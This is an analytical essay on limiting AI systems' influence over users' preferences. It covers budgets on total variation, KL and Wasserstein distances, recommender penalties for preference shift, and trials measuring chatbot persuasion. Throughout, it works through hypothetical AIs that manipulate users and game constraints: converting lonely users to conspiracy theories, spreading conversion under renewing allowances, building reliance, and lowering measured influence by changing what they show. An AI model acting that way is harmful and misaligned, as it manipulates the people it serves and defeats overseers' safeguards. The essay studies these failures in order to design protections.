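In Bob's case, suppose the AI finds the best policy for each penalty weight, with total variation as the distance. The weight then hovers around 700. Each round above 700 lowers it by 0.05α and each round below 700 raises it by 0.95α, so about one round in 20 produces a policy that always converts Bob, and the other 19 produce policies that never do. The conversion rate averages 5% over training, but a developer deploys only one policy, which could be one that always converts him.

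Achiam and colleagues note that policies trained by gradually adjusting the penalty weight may exceed the limit until training converges. Their method recalculates the weight at every update and keeps each new policy close to the last. In their experiments, it kept the constrained quantity near the limit throughout training, which gradual adjustment often did not.

Its formal guarantee is much weaker than its performance. The cost after an update can exceed the limit by up to √(2δ)·γ·c/(1 − γ)², where δ is the permitted KL divergence between successive policies, γ is the discount factor (the weight of each step relative to the one before), and c is the largest amount by which the new policy's action is expected to change the cost in any state. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the permitted excess is 1,400c. If the cost per step is at most 1, the discounted total cannot exceed 100, so the guarantee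 is informative only if c is below about 0.07.

That δ limits how far the AI's policy moves in one training update, not how much the AI influences people. Many small updates can still produce a policy that converts everybody.

Newer methods mostly improve the optimisation. Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025), in *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization*, guide training along a path inside the permitted region, and report better performance and tighter constraint enforcement than comparable methods. Such improvements help when there is a known cost to constrain, but for influence, the cost is hard to determine. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), which builds on the 2017 method, explains that data gathered under an old policy cannot give the exact cost of a new one, so the algorithm has to use an approximation. With people, that means predicting how a policy will change them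 before any of them has encountered it. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, attempted this in simulation, using a penalty instead of a hard bound.

### A few people changed completely

Even a 5% limit allows the AI to convert 50,000 out of a million users like Bob, each of whom then sees conspiracy theories at every step.

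It matters whether the limit on total variation applies to each user or to the average across users. Suppose 50,000 of the million users are lonely and would be especially profitable to convert. If the average may not exceed 0.05, the AI can convert all of them and leave everyone else alone. If the limit applies to each user separately, the AI can convert only about 2,500 of the lonely users, but it can also convert about 47,500 of the others. The AI can convert the same number of people under both limits, and the per-user limit only stops it from choosing whom to convert.

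Comparing the overall mix of opinions among users would be weaker still, because the AI could talk one person into a belief and another out of it without changing the mix.

A stricter limit requires every possible sequence of selves to be at most e^ε times as likely under the AI's policy as it would be naturally. With ε = 0.05, someone with a 1% natural chance of conversion could have at most a 1.05% chance with the AI. This rules out large increases that an average could conceal. But it also forbids any sequence with a natural probability of zero, so Bob again can't get his bus times.

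Another weakness of total variation is that it ignores how far a person moves. If the model tracks Bob's beliefs, telling him when his bus leaves produces a total variation of 1, the same as converting him with certainty.

The Wasserstein distance accounts for the size of the change. It requires a measure of how far apart any two selves are, and it is the smallest average distance people would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. A designer can also limit the largest move that any one person makes.

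Suppose trust in conspiracy theories is scored from 0 to 100, and every user would stay at 40 without the AI. One policy moves everyone to 41. Another moves 5% of users to 100 and leaves the rest at 40.

| Distance from inaction | Everyone moves from 40 to 41 | One person in 20 moves from 40 to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 1 | 0.05 |
| KL(policy ‖ inaction) | infinite | infinite |
| KL(inaction ‖ policy) | infinite | 0.051 |
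| Wasserstein | 1 | 3 |
| Largest individual move | 1 | 60 |

Most people would probably find the one-point shift less troubling, but only the measures in the last two rows give it the smaller distance. The Wasserstein distance is an average, so a limit of one point would still let the AI move one user in 60 from 40 to 100. A limit of five points on the largest individual move would prevent that, but it would let the AI push every user five points in the same direction, which might matter a good deal in an election.

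To use these distances, someone also has to decide how far apart two selves are. A scale for trust in conspiracy theories is easy enough to imagine. It is much less clear whether taking up running moves Alice further than losing her faith does, or whether getting fit should count as movement at all.

### Allowances that renew

So far the budget has covered the whole interaction. Suppose instead that the AI gets a new 5% budget at every step, measured from Bob's current self, and that conversion is permanent. After 20 steps, the chance that Bob is still his natural self is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the AI has had about a 64% chance of converting him without ever exceeding its budget.

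Much smaller allowances have the same problem over a long relationship. At 0.1% a day, the chance of conversion within a year is 31%. The chance also accumulates across separate systems, so ten assistants with a 5% allowance each could together bring it to 40%.

Any system that treats the user's current preferences as its starting point will renew the allowance in this way. To keep the total within 5% over 20 steps, the designer could allow 0.25% per step, because the total variation over a sequence is at most the sum of the allowances for each step. KL divergence is more convenient because the divergence between two distributions over sequences is exactly the sum of the expected divergences at each step, so a designer can keep a running total.

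Kanwal and Tran propose using both kinds of limit together, with a budget for the AI's cumulative influence relative to a baseline policy and a cap on its influence at each step. They suggest measuring the distance with the Wasserstein distance or the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL that is never infinite. With permanent conversion, a ten-step horizon, a total budget of 5% and a cap of 1% per step, Bob's AI would spread its attempts over the first five steps. Its expected reward would fall from 135 to about 126, but it would convert just as many Bobs, somewhat later. The cap is more useful as a safeguard against mistakes, because it gives a developer monitoring the system time to notice that something has gone wrong.

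The accumulation can be worse if the AI's own actions raise the allowance. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, studies an AI that can only give advice. In this model, the person follows the advice on a certain fraction of occasions, their reliance, and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. Each message can increase reliance by up to a fraction η of the room that remains. If reliance starts at r and does not fade within a session, then over τ rounds it can reach

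1 − (1 − η)^(τ−1) · (1 − r)

The exponent is τ − 1 because the AI's actions in the last round can't affect any later round. With η = 0.05, r = 0 and 21 rounds, reliance reaches 64%, by the same arithmetic as Bob's conversion.

Suppose a regulator requires that no message shift a person's behaviour, measured by total variation, by more than their current reliance on the AI. Every message would pass, because someone who follows advice 10% of the time can't be moved by more than 10%, and the limit rises to 60% once they follow it 60% of the time. Low reliance at deployment doesn't protect the person either, because the AI can raise it afterwards. Oberman proves that no bound based only on initial reliance, without regard to how long the relationship matters, can rule out an almost total loss of control.

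A cap on reliance limits the damage if something outside the conversation enforces it. If each round is worth between 0 and 1 to the person, then under a cap of r̄ the value they can secure for themselves falls by at most r̄/(1 − γ)². All the rounds together are worth at most 1/(1 − γ), so this bound is informative only when the cap is below 1 − γ. With γ = 0.95, a cap of 2% limits the loss to 8 out of a possible 20, while the bound for a cap of 5% is the full 20.

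Another safeguard is to reset the relationship from time to time. In one of Oberman's examples, an AI rewarded for approval can give up a little approval now to build reliance that will earn more later. This increases its total approval in sessions of 16 rounds but not in sessions of 15, so resetting after 15 rounds removes the incentive. The reset doesn't limit how reliant a trusting user can become within one session. Neither safeguard undoes what the AI has already steered the person into, and both give up some useful help.

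Oberman leaves changes in what people want to future work, and I would not expect both safeguards to carry over equally well.

A cap on reliance corresponds fairly closely to a total budget measured from a fixed starting point. The reset corresponds less closely to wiping a chatbot's memory, because the reset in the model restores the person's reliance to its earlier level, whereas wiping the chatbot's memory doesn't undo Bob's conversion.

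### The KL penalty in language-model training

Many developers already use a penalty of this general kind when they train chatbots. They start with a reference model, π_ref, which is usually the chatbot as it was before the current stage of training. They then train a new model, π, to maximise

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π(y | x) ‖ π_ref(y | x) )

where x is the conversation so far, y is the reply, r is a score that stands in for human approval, and β is the price of departing from the reference model. The main purpose is to stop the new model from exploiting errors in the score. But the penalty also limits, indirectly, how differently the two models can affect their users.

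Under the data-processing inequality, passing two distributions through the same random process cannot increase the KL divergence between them. A user's reaction to a reply is such a process, provided that the same reply affects the user in the same way whichever model wrote it. The sum of the replies' expected divergences over a conversation is an upper limit on the divergence between the two distributions over the user's successive selves.

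*Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies the same inequality to AI systems that support decisions in organisations. The vendor's training sets a KL budget, which limits how far the system's behaviour can move from its baseline. By the inequality, a limit on the model's outputs also limits the resulting actions. Customers can shift the system's behaviour within the budget through prompts, but they cannot enlarge the budget.

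This protection has a serious gap for users' preferences, because the reference model also talks to people and may influence them itself. If it flatters users until they stop questioning it, a new model with zero KL divergence from it will do exactly the same. If each release uses the previous one as its reference, each can diverge from the last by the full amount allowed.

The guarantee is also weak at the sizes of divergence that training can easily produce. Pinsker's inequality converts KL into total variation:

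TV(P, Q) ≤ √( KL(P ‖ Q) / 2 )

To guarantee a total variation of at most 0.05, the KL divergence must be no more than 0.005 nats. Spread over 20 replies, that is 0.00025 nats each. At 2 nats the inequality only bounds total variation by 1, which is true of any two distributions.

A system can exceed 2 nats of divergence from the reference model by drawing 20 replies from it and sending the one with the highest score. With n replies and no ties, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 2.05 nats for n = 20. Pinsker's inequality then gives no useful bound even after a single reply, although the reference model generated every word.

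A KL limit can still bound the probability of particular events when Pinsker's inequality gives only a trivial bound. Suppose the reference model gives a manipulative reply once in 10,000 times. With a limit of 2 nats, a new model could give such replies up to about 28% of the time, and few users would find that reassuring. Even at 0.005 nats, the rate could rise to about 0.23%, or 23 times the reference model's rate.

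These figures assume a hard limit on KL divergence, but the training objective only penalizes it. If the new model does at least as well as the reference model on that objective, its average KL divergence is at most its gain in average score divided by β. With scores between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, this allows up to 10 nats. The average is also taken over conversations, so 0.1 nats could mean 2 nats for one user in 20 and no change for anyone else.

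## A recommender trained not to shift its users' preferences

To penalise an AI's influence, a developer has to estimate what users want now and what they would have wanted without the AI, neither of which is recorded in click logs. Two years before the paper that introduced the DR-MDP, Carroll and colleagues proposed a way to estimate both for recommender systems, which choose the posts, videos or products that people see. They tested it on simulated users, whose preferences were known, so they could check the estimates.

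They worried most about long-horizon recommenders, which maximise engagement over many steps. As under real-time reward, such a recommender can gain by making users easier to please or predict. A myopic recommender maximises engagement only at the current step, so it gains nothing by planning to change users in this way, though it can still shift their preferences as a side effect.

### From clicks to preferences

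At each step, the recommender shows a selection of items, called a slate, and the user picks one. The model represents the user's preferences as a vector u and each item as a vector x. Engagement is their dot product, x·u, which is high when the item matches the preferences.

A click doesn't reveal u directly, because it also depends on what else was on the slate. Carroll and colleagues therefore assume a known choice model. The probability of picking an item is proportional to its share of the slate multiplied by exp(β x·u), where β sets how consistently people pick what they like. The method then has four steps:

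1. A neural network reads a user's past slates and clicks, and outputs a probability distribution over the user's preferences at the next step.
2. The choice model converts that distribution, together with the next slate, into a probability for each possible click.
3. Training adjusts the network to make the clicks that users really made more probable. The network never sees a preference.
4. To test a recommender before deployment, the developer lets it choose a slate, draws a click from the network's prediction, adds both to the history and repeats. Averaging many such runs gives a forecast of the user's preferences.

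The first network predicts how users' preferences will change next, but the current recommender may already have changed those preferences. The penalty requires an estimate of how the same person's preferences would have developed under another recommender from the first day. A second network infers the user's initial preferences from later clicks, and a third predicts forwards from there. Because only the initial preferences carry over, two people who started with the same tastes but different expectations of the feed would get the same counterfactual history.

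### Safe shifts and the distance from them

Carroll and colleagues don't try to define bad preference changes. Instead they list some changes they are willing to trust, called safe shifts, and measure how far other changes depart from them:

D = Σ_t E[ x_t · u_t^π − x_t · u_t^safe ]

Here x_t is the item the user chose at step t under the recommender's policy π, u_t^π is the user's preferences at that step, and u_t^safe is the preferences the user would have had under the safe shift. The distance is the engagement of the chosen items measured by the user's actual preferences, minus their engagement measured by the safe-shift preferences.

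The distance from a user's initial preferences depends on what the recommender shows, so it is not a distance in the usual sense. Suppose preferences and items are directions on a circle, engagement is the cosine of the angle between them, and a recommender moves a user from 0° to 90°. The user has moved equally far whatever the recommender shows next, but the distance is 1 per step if it shows items at 90°, 0 if it shows items at 45°, which both versions of the user like equally, and −0.37 if it shows items at 30°.

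A recommender can therefore lower its measured influence by changing the items instead of influencing the user less. The formula does detect the case that worried its designers most, where a system shifts people's preferences and then shows them content they would have disliked before.

Carroll and colleagues define a safe preference shift in two ways. Under the first, only no shift at all is safe, so any change from the user's initial preferences counts against the recommender. They call this proposal "very crude", and they don't want a system that actively keeps people's preferences from changing.

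The second is the path that preferences would take under a random recommender, which stands in for their natural evolution. The ideal would be the path of a person who could see all available content and choose freely among it, but nobody has data on such people. Random slates at least remove the influence of the recommender's objective.

The penalised objective subtracts both distances from engagement, with weights ν₁ and ν₂. Substituting the formula for D gives, at each step,

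(1 − ν₁ − ν₂) x_t · u_t^π + ν₁ x_t · u_0 + ν₂ x_t · u_t^random

The penalty therefore amounts to a weighted combination of three terms. The first is the real-time reward, the second scores everything by the user's initial preferences, and the third is the natural shifts reward with a random recommender in place of inaction. Carroll and colleagues weighted the three equally, which corresponds to ν₁ = ν₂ = 1/3.

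If the two penalties in this version of the objective add up to more than 1, the actual user's engagement gets a negative weight, and the recommender is rewarded for making people enjoy their feed less. A cautious developer who kept raising the penalty would eventually exceed that threshold.

Adding the distances also makes the standard stricter than the idea of safe shifts suggests. Even if a user's preferences developed exactly as they would have under the random recommender, there would usually still be a penalty for moving away from the initial preferences. Carroll and colleagues describe the combination as hedging their bets.

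Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, call the reasoning promising but the execution lacking. They object that neither standard depends on whether the user welcomes the change. One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but wants to like them. A recommender that brought this about would depart from the initial preferences, and probably from the random path as well.

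Ashton and Franklin propose that recommenders learn people's preferences about their own preferences, and ask for consent before showing something likely to change them, much as film ratings warn viewers in advance. This would help in the mushroom example. But they concede that a recommender might then change those higher-level preferences instead in order to get consent.

### Users built to be tempting

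In the simulation, preferences and items are directions on a circle, as in the example above. Users' preferences start around 130°, with a standard deviation of 20°, and content is spread evenly across all directions. Users choose more consistently when their preferences are near 80° and especially near 270°, so a recommender can get the most engagement from people it has moved there.

The users' preferences change by a rule adapted from an economic model in which people partly choose their own preferences. Users lean towards tastes they expect the feed to satisfy, but they also care how well off they would be, judged by their present tastes. They expect whatever dominates the current slate to dominate future ones even more. If a recommender keeps showing one kind of item, they gradually come to like it.

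When users saw random slates, their preferences drifted towards 80°. The long-horizon recommender pushed them in the opposite direction and concentrated them in one small region. The myopic recommender did the same to a lesser degree.

Carroll and colleagues first trained recommenders directly on these users and scored them with full knowledge of the users' rules. The table gives total scores per user, averaged over 1,000 runs.

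| Recommender | Engagement | Same items judged by initial preferences | Same items judged by random-recommender preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The paper's main comparison uses the sum. By that measure, the long-horizon recommender is 35% worse than the myopic one, which is 40% worse than the penalised long-horizon one. Only the penalised recommender was trained to maximise this sum, so its higher score shows that the training worked but is weak evidence that the sum measures anything users would care about. The study's only other check was whether the plotted shifts looked undesirable to its authors.

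The separate columns are more informative. With the penalty, the long-horizon recommender's distance from the random path fell from 8.58 to 0.71, and its distance from the initial preferences fell from 7.57 to −0.93. The negative value means that users ended up liking their items less than their initial selves would have, which is a mild version of the writer's curse. If their preferences had not changed, the distance would be zero.

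Engagement fell 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but few companies would agree. The loss is only 8% relative to the myopic recommender, which may be the fairer baseline for a platform that doesn't yet plan over long horizons.

The penalised myopic recommender did better than the ordinary myopic one on every measure, including engagement. Its engagement was 17% lower than the long-horizon recommender's, while the ordinary myopic one's was 30% lower. Carroll and colleagues describe its behaviour as "somewhat arbitrary", since it pursues the penalised objective one step at a time, so it would be rash to expect the same result elsewhere.

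### Training on estimated users

A real developer doesn't know the rules by which users' preferences change, and shouldn't deploy a manipulative recommender on people just to learn them. Carroll and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with the neural networks in place of the users. They used 7,500 of their 10,000 recorded ten-step histories for training.

A penalised recommender trained on the estimated users did almost as well with the original simulated users as one trained on them directly (a sum of 15.52 against 16.05). Its engagement was 5.48, 14% less than that of an unpenalised recommender trained the same way.

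The networks were less good at measuring how much influence a recommender had. Subtracting the scores in the paper gives these distances from the random-recommender path:

| Long-horizon recommender | True distance | Estimated distance |
|---|---|---|
| Unpenalised, trained on the original users | 8.58 | 3.53 |
| Unpenalised, trained on the estimated users | 8.23 | 5.01 |
| Penalised, trained on the original users | 0.71 | 1.54 |
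| Penalised, trained on the estimated users | 1.05 | 1.37 |

The estimates correctly put both unpenalised recommenders far above the penalised ones, which is enough for choosing between the two kinds. Using the estimates to enforce a hard limit would be much less safe, because the first recommender in the table would pass a limit of 4 although its true distance was more than twice that.

The training data probably explain part of the error. Half the histories came from a recommender that picked a random type of slate, and the other half from one that showed the full range of content 80% of the time. Neither pushed users persistently in one direction, so the networks were trained on plenty of behaviour like the random recommender's but very little like that of the recommender they were most needed to evaluate. Real platforms may have more varied records, but presumably not of every strategy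 a new system might discover.

Carroll and colleagues also tested the effect of a wrong choice model by giving the network incorrect values for how consistently users choose in different parts of the circle. The network's estimates of preferences stayed close to the best possible ones, though larger errors made them worse. The errors also made its click predictions less accurate, which a developer could observe and use to improve the choice model.

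This is a fairly easy test, because the formula was still right. Someone who clicks on posts that make them angry would break the assumption that people tend to pick what they like, and the network might treat the anger as a preference. Better click prediction can't fully establish whether the inferred preferences are correct, since different preferences can produce the same clicks.

### What the assumed dynamics leave open

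The simulation is a proof of concept that a network can use clicks to recover users' hidden preferences and how they change, given a roughly correct choice model, a one-dimensional space of tastes and reasonably varied data. It cannot show how much any real recommender shifts its users' preferences, which would take experiments on real people to measure. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the setting to reward manipulation, and that real users' preferences probably change in more complicated ways, partly through beliefs about the world.

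The simulated users also have to pick something from every slate. Real users can stop clicking, and that alone can change the result. In the model of *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025), opinions run from −1 to 1, and a user who always clicks ends up at a weighted average of their original opinion and the recommended one. For example, a user who starts at −1 and receives recommendations at +1 ends up at 0.2, on the other side of the issue, if their original opinion has a weight of 0.4. A user who clicks less as they notice their opinion drifting can keep the change within a limit they choose.

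*Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) extends this to 10,000 simulated people who also influence one another. People who clicked less ended up with opinions close to those in a comparison run where nobody clicked, but they didn't return to their initial opinions because their neighbours still influenced them. This counts against using initial preferences as a safe shift, since the recommender would be penalised for changes that neighbours caused.

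### Later recommender experiments

Later studies have mostly changed what the penalty is for. *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues, 2024) penalises harm instead of preference change. Its recommender never shows harmful films, but users can ignore its recommendations and find such films themselves, and their tastes shift towards whatever they watch.

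Chee and colleagues prove that if the recommender treats tastes as fixed, the penalty makes no difference, however large it is. The best policy is still to show whatever the user is most likely to click, because every click on a recommended film is one fewer chance to pick a harmful one. A penalty on preference shift would also have no effect, since the system would always predict a shift of zero.

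They then tested a recommender that does model changing tastes, using film and user profiles derived from real ratings. For each of five genres, they took 100 users and 100 films, and counted a film as harmful if its parental guide rated it severe in any category. For action films, the probability of a harmful choice was 5.5% and the click rate was 81%, compared with 7.1% and 78% for a recommender that ignored changes in taste. The other four genres showed the same pattern.

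This recommender does well partly because it influences people. It favours films that users will come to like more and that are unlike the harmful ones. A constraint on preference shift could forbid this. Whether the constraint or the recommender is at fault depends on how far one trusts whoever drew up the list of harmful films.

*Network-aware Recommender System via Online Feedback Optimization* (2024) penalises extreme opinions. Its recommender learns from clicks, which avoids the large assumption that we know how opinions change, although it does assume that they settle before each new round of recommendations. Because the penalty ignores how far opinions have moved, the recommender could turn a mild supporter of some policy into a mild opponent without being penalised.

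The closest recent relative of the penalty on preference shift comes from control theory. Mariano and Frasca (2026), in *Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, reward engagement but penalise deviation from the opinions that users would reach without recommendations. They also penalise extreme opinions and strong recommendations. If each of these has a single weight for all users and topics, their main condition for a well-behaved recommender is

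w_deviation + w_extremity > w_engagement² / (4 · w_strength)

The reason is easiest to see for one user whose natural opinion is neutral. Engagement is the product of the opinion and the recommendation, so it grows as both become more extreme. Once the platform picks the best recommendation for each opinion, its cost function is proportional to the left side of the condition minus the right side, times the square of the opinion. If the right side is larger, the platform benefits from making the opinion more extreme without limit. In two of Mariano and Frasca's three examples where the condition fails, opinions diverged. In the third, no best recommendation existed.

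Because the engagement weight is squared, a platform that doubles it needs four times the combined penalty to meet the condition, which is useful to know when setting these weights by trial and error. But the condition guarantees only stability. It can hold with almost no weight on deviation if the penalty on extreme opinions is large enough, and people can settle at a stable opinion far from their natural one.

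A follow-up paper, *Structured Positive-Definite Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (Mariano and Frasca, 2026), applies a similar objective to 20 simulated users with opinions on three topics, and gives deviation a larger weight than engagement (1 against 0.6). The same formulas and weights can be applied to a simpler case with one user, one topic and no neighbours, where the user is as attached to inner beliefs as six of the 20 users are. If that user's natural opinion is 1 and neutral is 0, the best long-run opinion under the formulas is about 0.49. The recommender would move the user about halfway to neutral despite the penalty, mainly because the objective also favours weak recommendations, which pull opinions towards the middle in this model.

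Learned models of users have also developed since 2022, though not always to limit preference shift. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) trains recommenders on a simulated user to raise engagement, including over ten-turn interactions. The researchers call the user model a useful stand-in for reward but "not an oracle". When they changed five-star ratings in a user's history to one star, the model's predicted interest in related items dropped sharply. This test checks that the model responds to evidence about a person's tastes, but a penalty on preference shift needs a model that also predicts how recommendations would change those tastes.

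## Measuring an AI's influence on real people

To apply any of these limits, a developer needs to know which selves a person could become, how each would judge the AI's actions, and how the person would have changed without the AI. The recommender study made such estimates for simulated users. For real people, Carroll and colleagues only sketch a procedure, which requires a large and varied group of people and records of how people and their circumstances changed as they interacted with AI systems.

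1. List every cognitive state θ that at least one person in the group is in now.
2. For each θ, run a reward-learning method on everyone in that state together. This gives an estimate of R_θ.
3. Use the records to estimate how likely each action is to lead to each next state of the world and each next self.

The result is a complete DR-MDP. A developer can run the inaction policy in it and read off the natural evolution.

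The second step assumes that people in the same cognitive state judge actions alike, and the third assumes that they also change alike. Both assumptions are more plausible when each state is described in detail, but more detail leaves fewer people in each state. Ten yes-or-no traits give 1,024 possible selves. With five possible actions and 100 observations of each self under each action, the developer needs more than half a million observations, even if the outside world has no effect on the results.

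Describing people in coarser categories requires less data but can hide an objection. Suppose 90% of the people in one category rate an action at 20 and the other 10% rate it at −50. The pooled estimate is 13, so the model no longer represents the self who would have objected.

The procedure also requires someone to observe each person's cognitive state, which the recommender study avoided only by assuming a known choice model.

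Coverage is probably the hardest requirement, because the list must include every self that the AI's policy can produce. People alive today have been shaped only by existing influences. If nobody has yet spent two years with a certain kind of companion chatbot, the list will be missing the selves it would produce in that time.

The designer must also decide what counts as part of the self and what counts as part of the world. Someone who has just eaten breakfast no longer wants the assistant to serve it. Carroll and colleagues would rather not count this, or most changes in belief, as a change of reward function, but current learning methods count both. Treating beliefs as part of the world helps only if the objective then gives the AI no incentive to deceive people. For instance, the objective could score each step as the person would if their beliefs were correct.

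### A control group in place of inaction

Nobody can observe how a chatbot's users would have developed without it, but a randomised trial can provide an estimate. If researchers decide at random who gets the chatbot, the two groups differ at the start only by chance, and a later difference between them estimates the chatbot's average influence. This average can hide different effects on individuals. If 10% of each group take up a conspiracy theory, the chatbot may have had no effect, or it may have converted some people and protected an equal number of others.

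In a large early example, Twitter kept a random control group of nearly two million daily active accounts on a reverse-chronological feed without personalisation. In *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, Huszár, Belli and colleagues (2021) found that the ranking algorithm amplified the mainstream political right more than the mainstream left in six of the seven countries they studied. Their results cover what people saw, so they don't show whether anyone's views changed. The control group was also only partly free of the algorithm's influence, because its members could still follow and talk to people who used the ranked feed.

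Trials of conversational AI rarely compare it with no AI. The control group may have a neutral chat, use an unmodified chatbot, or talk to a human stranger. If the controls use an unmodified chatbot, the trial measures what the modification adds and leaves out any effect of the ordinary chatbot.

### Attitudes

The trials also differ in whether they measure changes in beliefs, attitudes, moods or values. A belief concerns how things are. An attitude is a favourable or unfavourable view of something, such as a policy. A mood is a passing feeling, and a value is a standard by which someone judges many things. A change in any of these can produce a different self, but many people who would welcome an AI that corrected their beliefs would object if it changed their values.

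Most of the evidence concerns political attitudes. In the largest set of experiments, 76,977 UK adults talked for an average of nine minutes to one of 19 language models that tried to persuade them on one of 707 issues (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*). Those who talked to the most persuasive version of GPT-4o moved about 12 points on a 100-point scale of agreement, compared with people who had no persuasive conversation. After a month, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate, so some of the change in attitudes probably rested on false beliefs.

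Persistence was similar in an American election experiment. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports that chatbots moved Donald Trump's supporters almost four points out of 100 towards Kamala Harris, and that a third of the effect remained after a month.

An AI can also be more persuasive than skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with elite debaters, among others, in four experiments with 6,923 people. The debaters moved attitudes 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and the AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. When the researchers held the AI to human message lengths and writing speeds, its effect fell by 4.2 points, and it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. A developer who wants an AI to have less influence could therefore start by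 making its replies shorter and slower, at least where the influence comes from argument.

In all these experiments, people had a conversation meant to persuade them. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) tested something closer to ordinary use. The trial randomly assigned 3,160 people to a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up, an unmodified chatbot, or an unmodified chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of quiet persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people differ), while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points.

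Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into a debate. That inference is fair for a chatbot that waits for the subject to arise, but weaker for one that learns to raise the subject itself. Even an effect of 1 percentage point amounts to 10,000 people for every million users.

### Moods, preferences and values

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, measured several kinds of change in the same people. They adjusted a language model's internal activity to make it more or less "relationship-seeking", for example by having it express emotions and confide in the user. Then 2,028 UK adults each talked to one version every weekday for four weeks.

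The relationship-seeking versions left people in a slightly better mood than the relationship-avoiding ones did (2.5 points on a 100-point scale), but this advantage shrank over the month. People's wish for future AI companionship was also 5.8 points higher, and their belief that AI is really conscious was 4.9 points higher. The estimated effect on emotional health was zero, plus or minus 0.05 standard deviations. A developer who tracked only mood would have missed the effects on what people wanted and believed.

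In a separate trial, 1,506 people each had only one conversation with a chatbot. A month later, the type of chatbot had no detectable effect on their wish for companionship or their belief about consciousness. Single-session tests may therefore miss the changes that matter most for a long relationship.

Preferences about whom to confide in also change with experience. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), people spent five minutes describing an emotional experience to either an AI or a human stranger. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a stranger.

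Most of the gap between the groups came from people who talked to a stranger and then wanted to talk to another one. About 68% of the AI group and 62% of the human group had chosen AI before the conversation, and the AI group hardly changed afterwards, which suggests that talking to the AI did not greatly increase people's preference for it. The experiment had no group that talked to nobody, so whether the AI or the stranger influenced people depends on which conversation we treat as inaction.

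Shi and colleagues also ran a 28-day trial with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The share who would choose an AI for personal matters rose from 31.6% to 43.2% among those who discussed personal topics and from 24.9% to 34.4% among those who discussed anything they liked, but fell from 20.2% to 19.0% among those who discussed impersonal topics. This contrast suggests that personal conversations changed people's preferences, but dropout weakens the evidence. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, those who remained already differed between groups at the start (31.6% against 20.2%), possibly because dropout was uneven. The analysis adjusts for initial preferences, but not for every way in which people who dropped out may differ from those who stayed.

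There is less evidence on values. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 people rated how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting an underqualified relative. They then discussed some of the acts with a chatbot instructed to change their ratings. Where it argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0 on a nine-point scale, and was 6.8 two weeks later. Participants found this chatbot no more convincing than a neutral one.

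The size of the effect is hard to trust because of the study's design. The chatbot argued for leniency when the first rating was above 5 and for strictness when it was below 5. Ratings are noisy, as the repeated kidney-allocation questions showed, and an unusually high one tends to be followed by a lower one even without persuasion, so the drop could be mistaken for the chatbot's influence. The control ratings stayed level, but they started near the middle of the scale, where such errors roughly cancel. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this explanation out. A larger trial could settle the question by choosing at random which way the chatbot argues.

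These results also concern judgements of particular acts, which may change even if the underlying values don't. Participants' views on how severely to punish the same acts shifted much less consistently.

Some lasting changes are welcome. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) reports a trial with 400 participants in which a reflective conversation with an AI raised intellectual humility, roughly the readiness to accept that one may be wrong. The standardised effect was 0.41, and the estimate was the same after 14 days, though the margin of error is wide enough that about half the effect could have faded undetected. The strict constraint on influence would forbid this conversation too.

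### How many people a trial needs

Suppose a developer wants to detect an average shift of 0.05 standard deviations between two equal groups. The usual convention asks for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the shift if it exists, and a 5% chance of a false alarm if it doesn't. The number of people needed in each group is

n = 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where d is the shift in standard deviations, 1.96 comes from the false-alarm rate and 0.84 from the power. For d = 0.05, n is about 6,300. Halving the shift quadruples the number, to about 25,000.

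By this formula, reliably detecting Kalla's 0.034 would take about 13,600 people per group, more than four times as many as took part in the whole trial. Adjusting for people's starting attitudes reduces the number needed, because it removes differences that existed beforehand. If the correlation between starting and final attitudes is ρ, the number is multiplied by 1 − ρ², so a correlation of 0.8 would bring it down to about 4,900 per group. With three equal groups, Kalla's trial would need a correlation of about 0.96 to detect this effect reliably. The trial is therefore strong evidence against a large average effect, but weaker evidence on whether a very small one exists.

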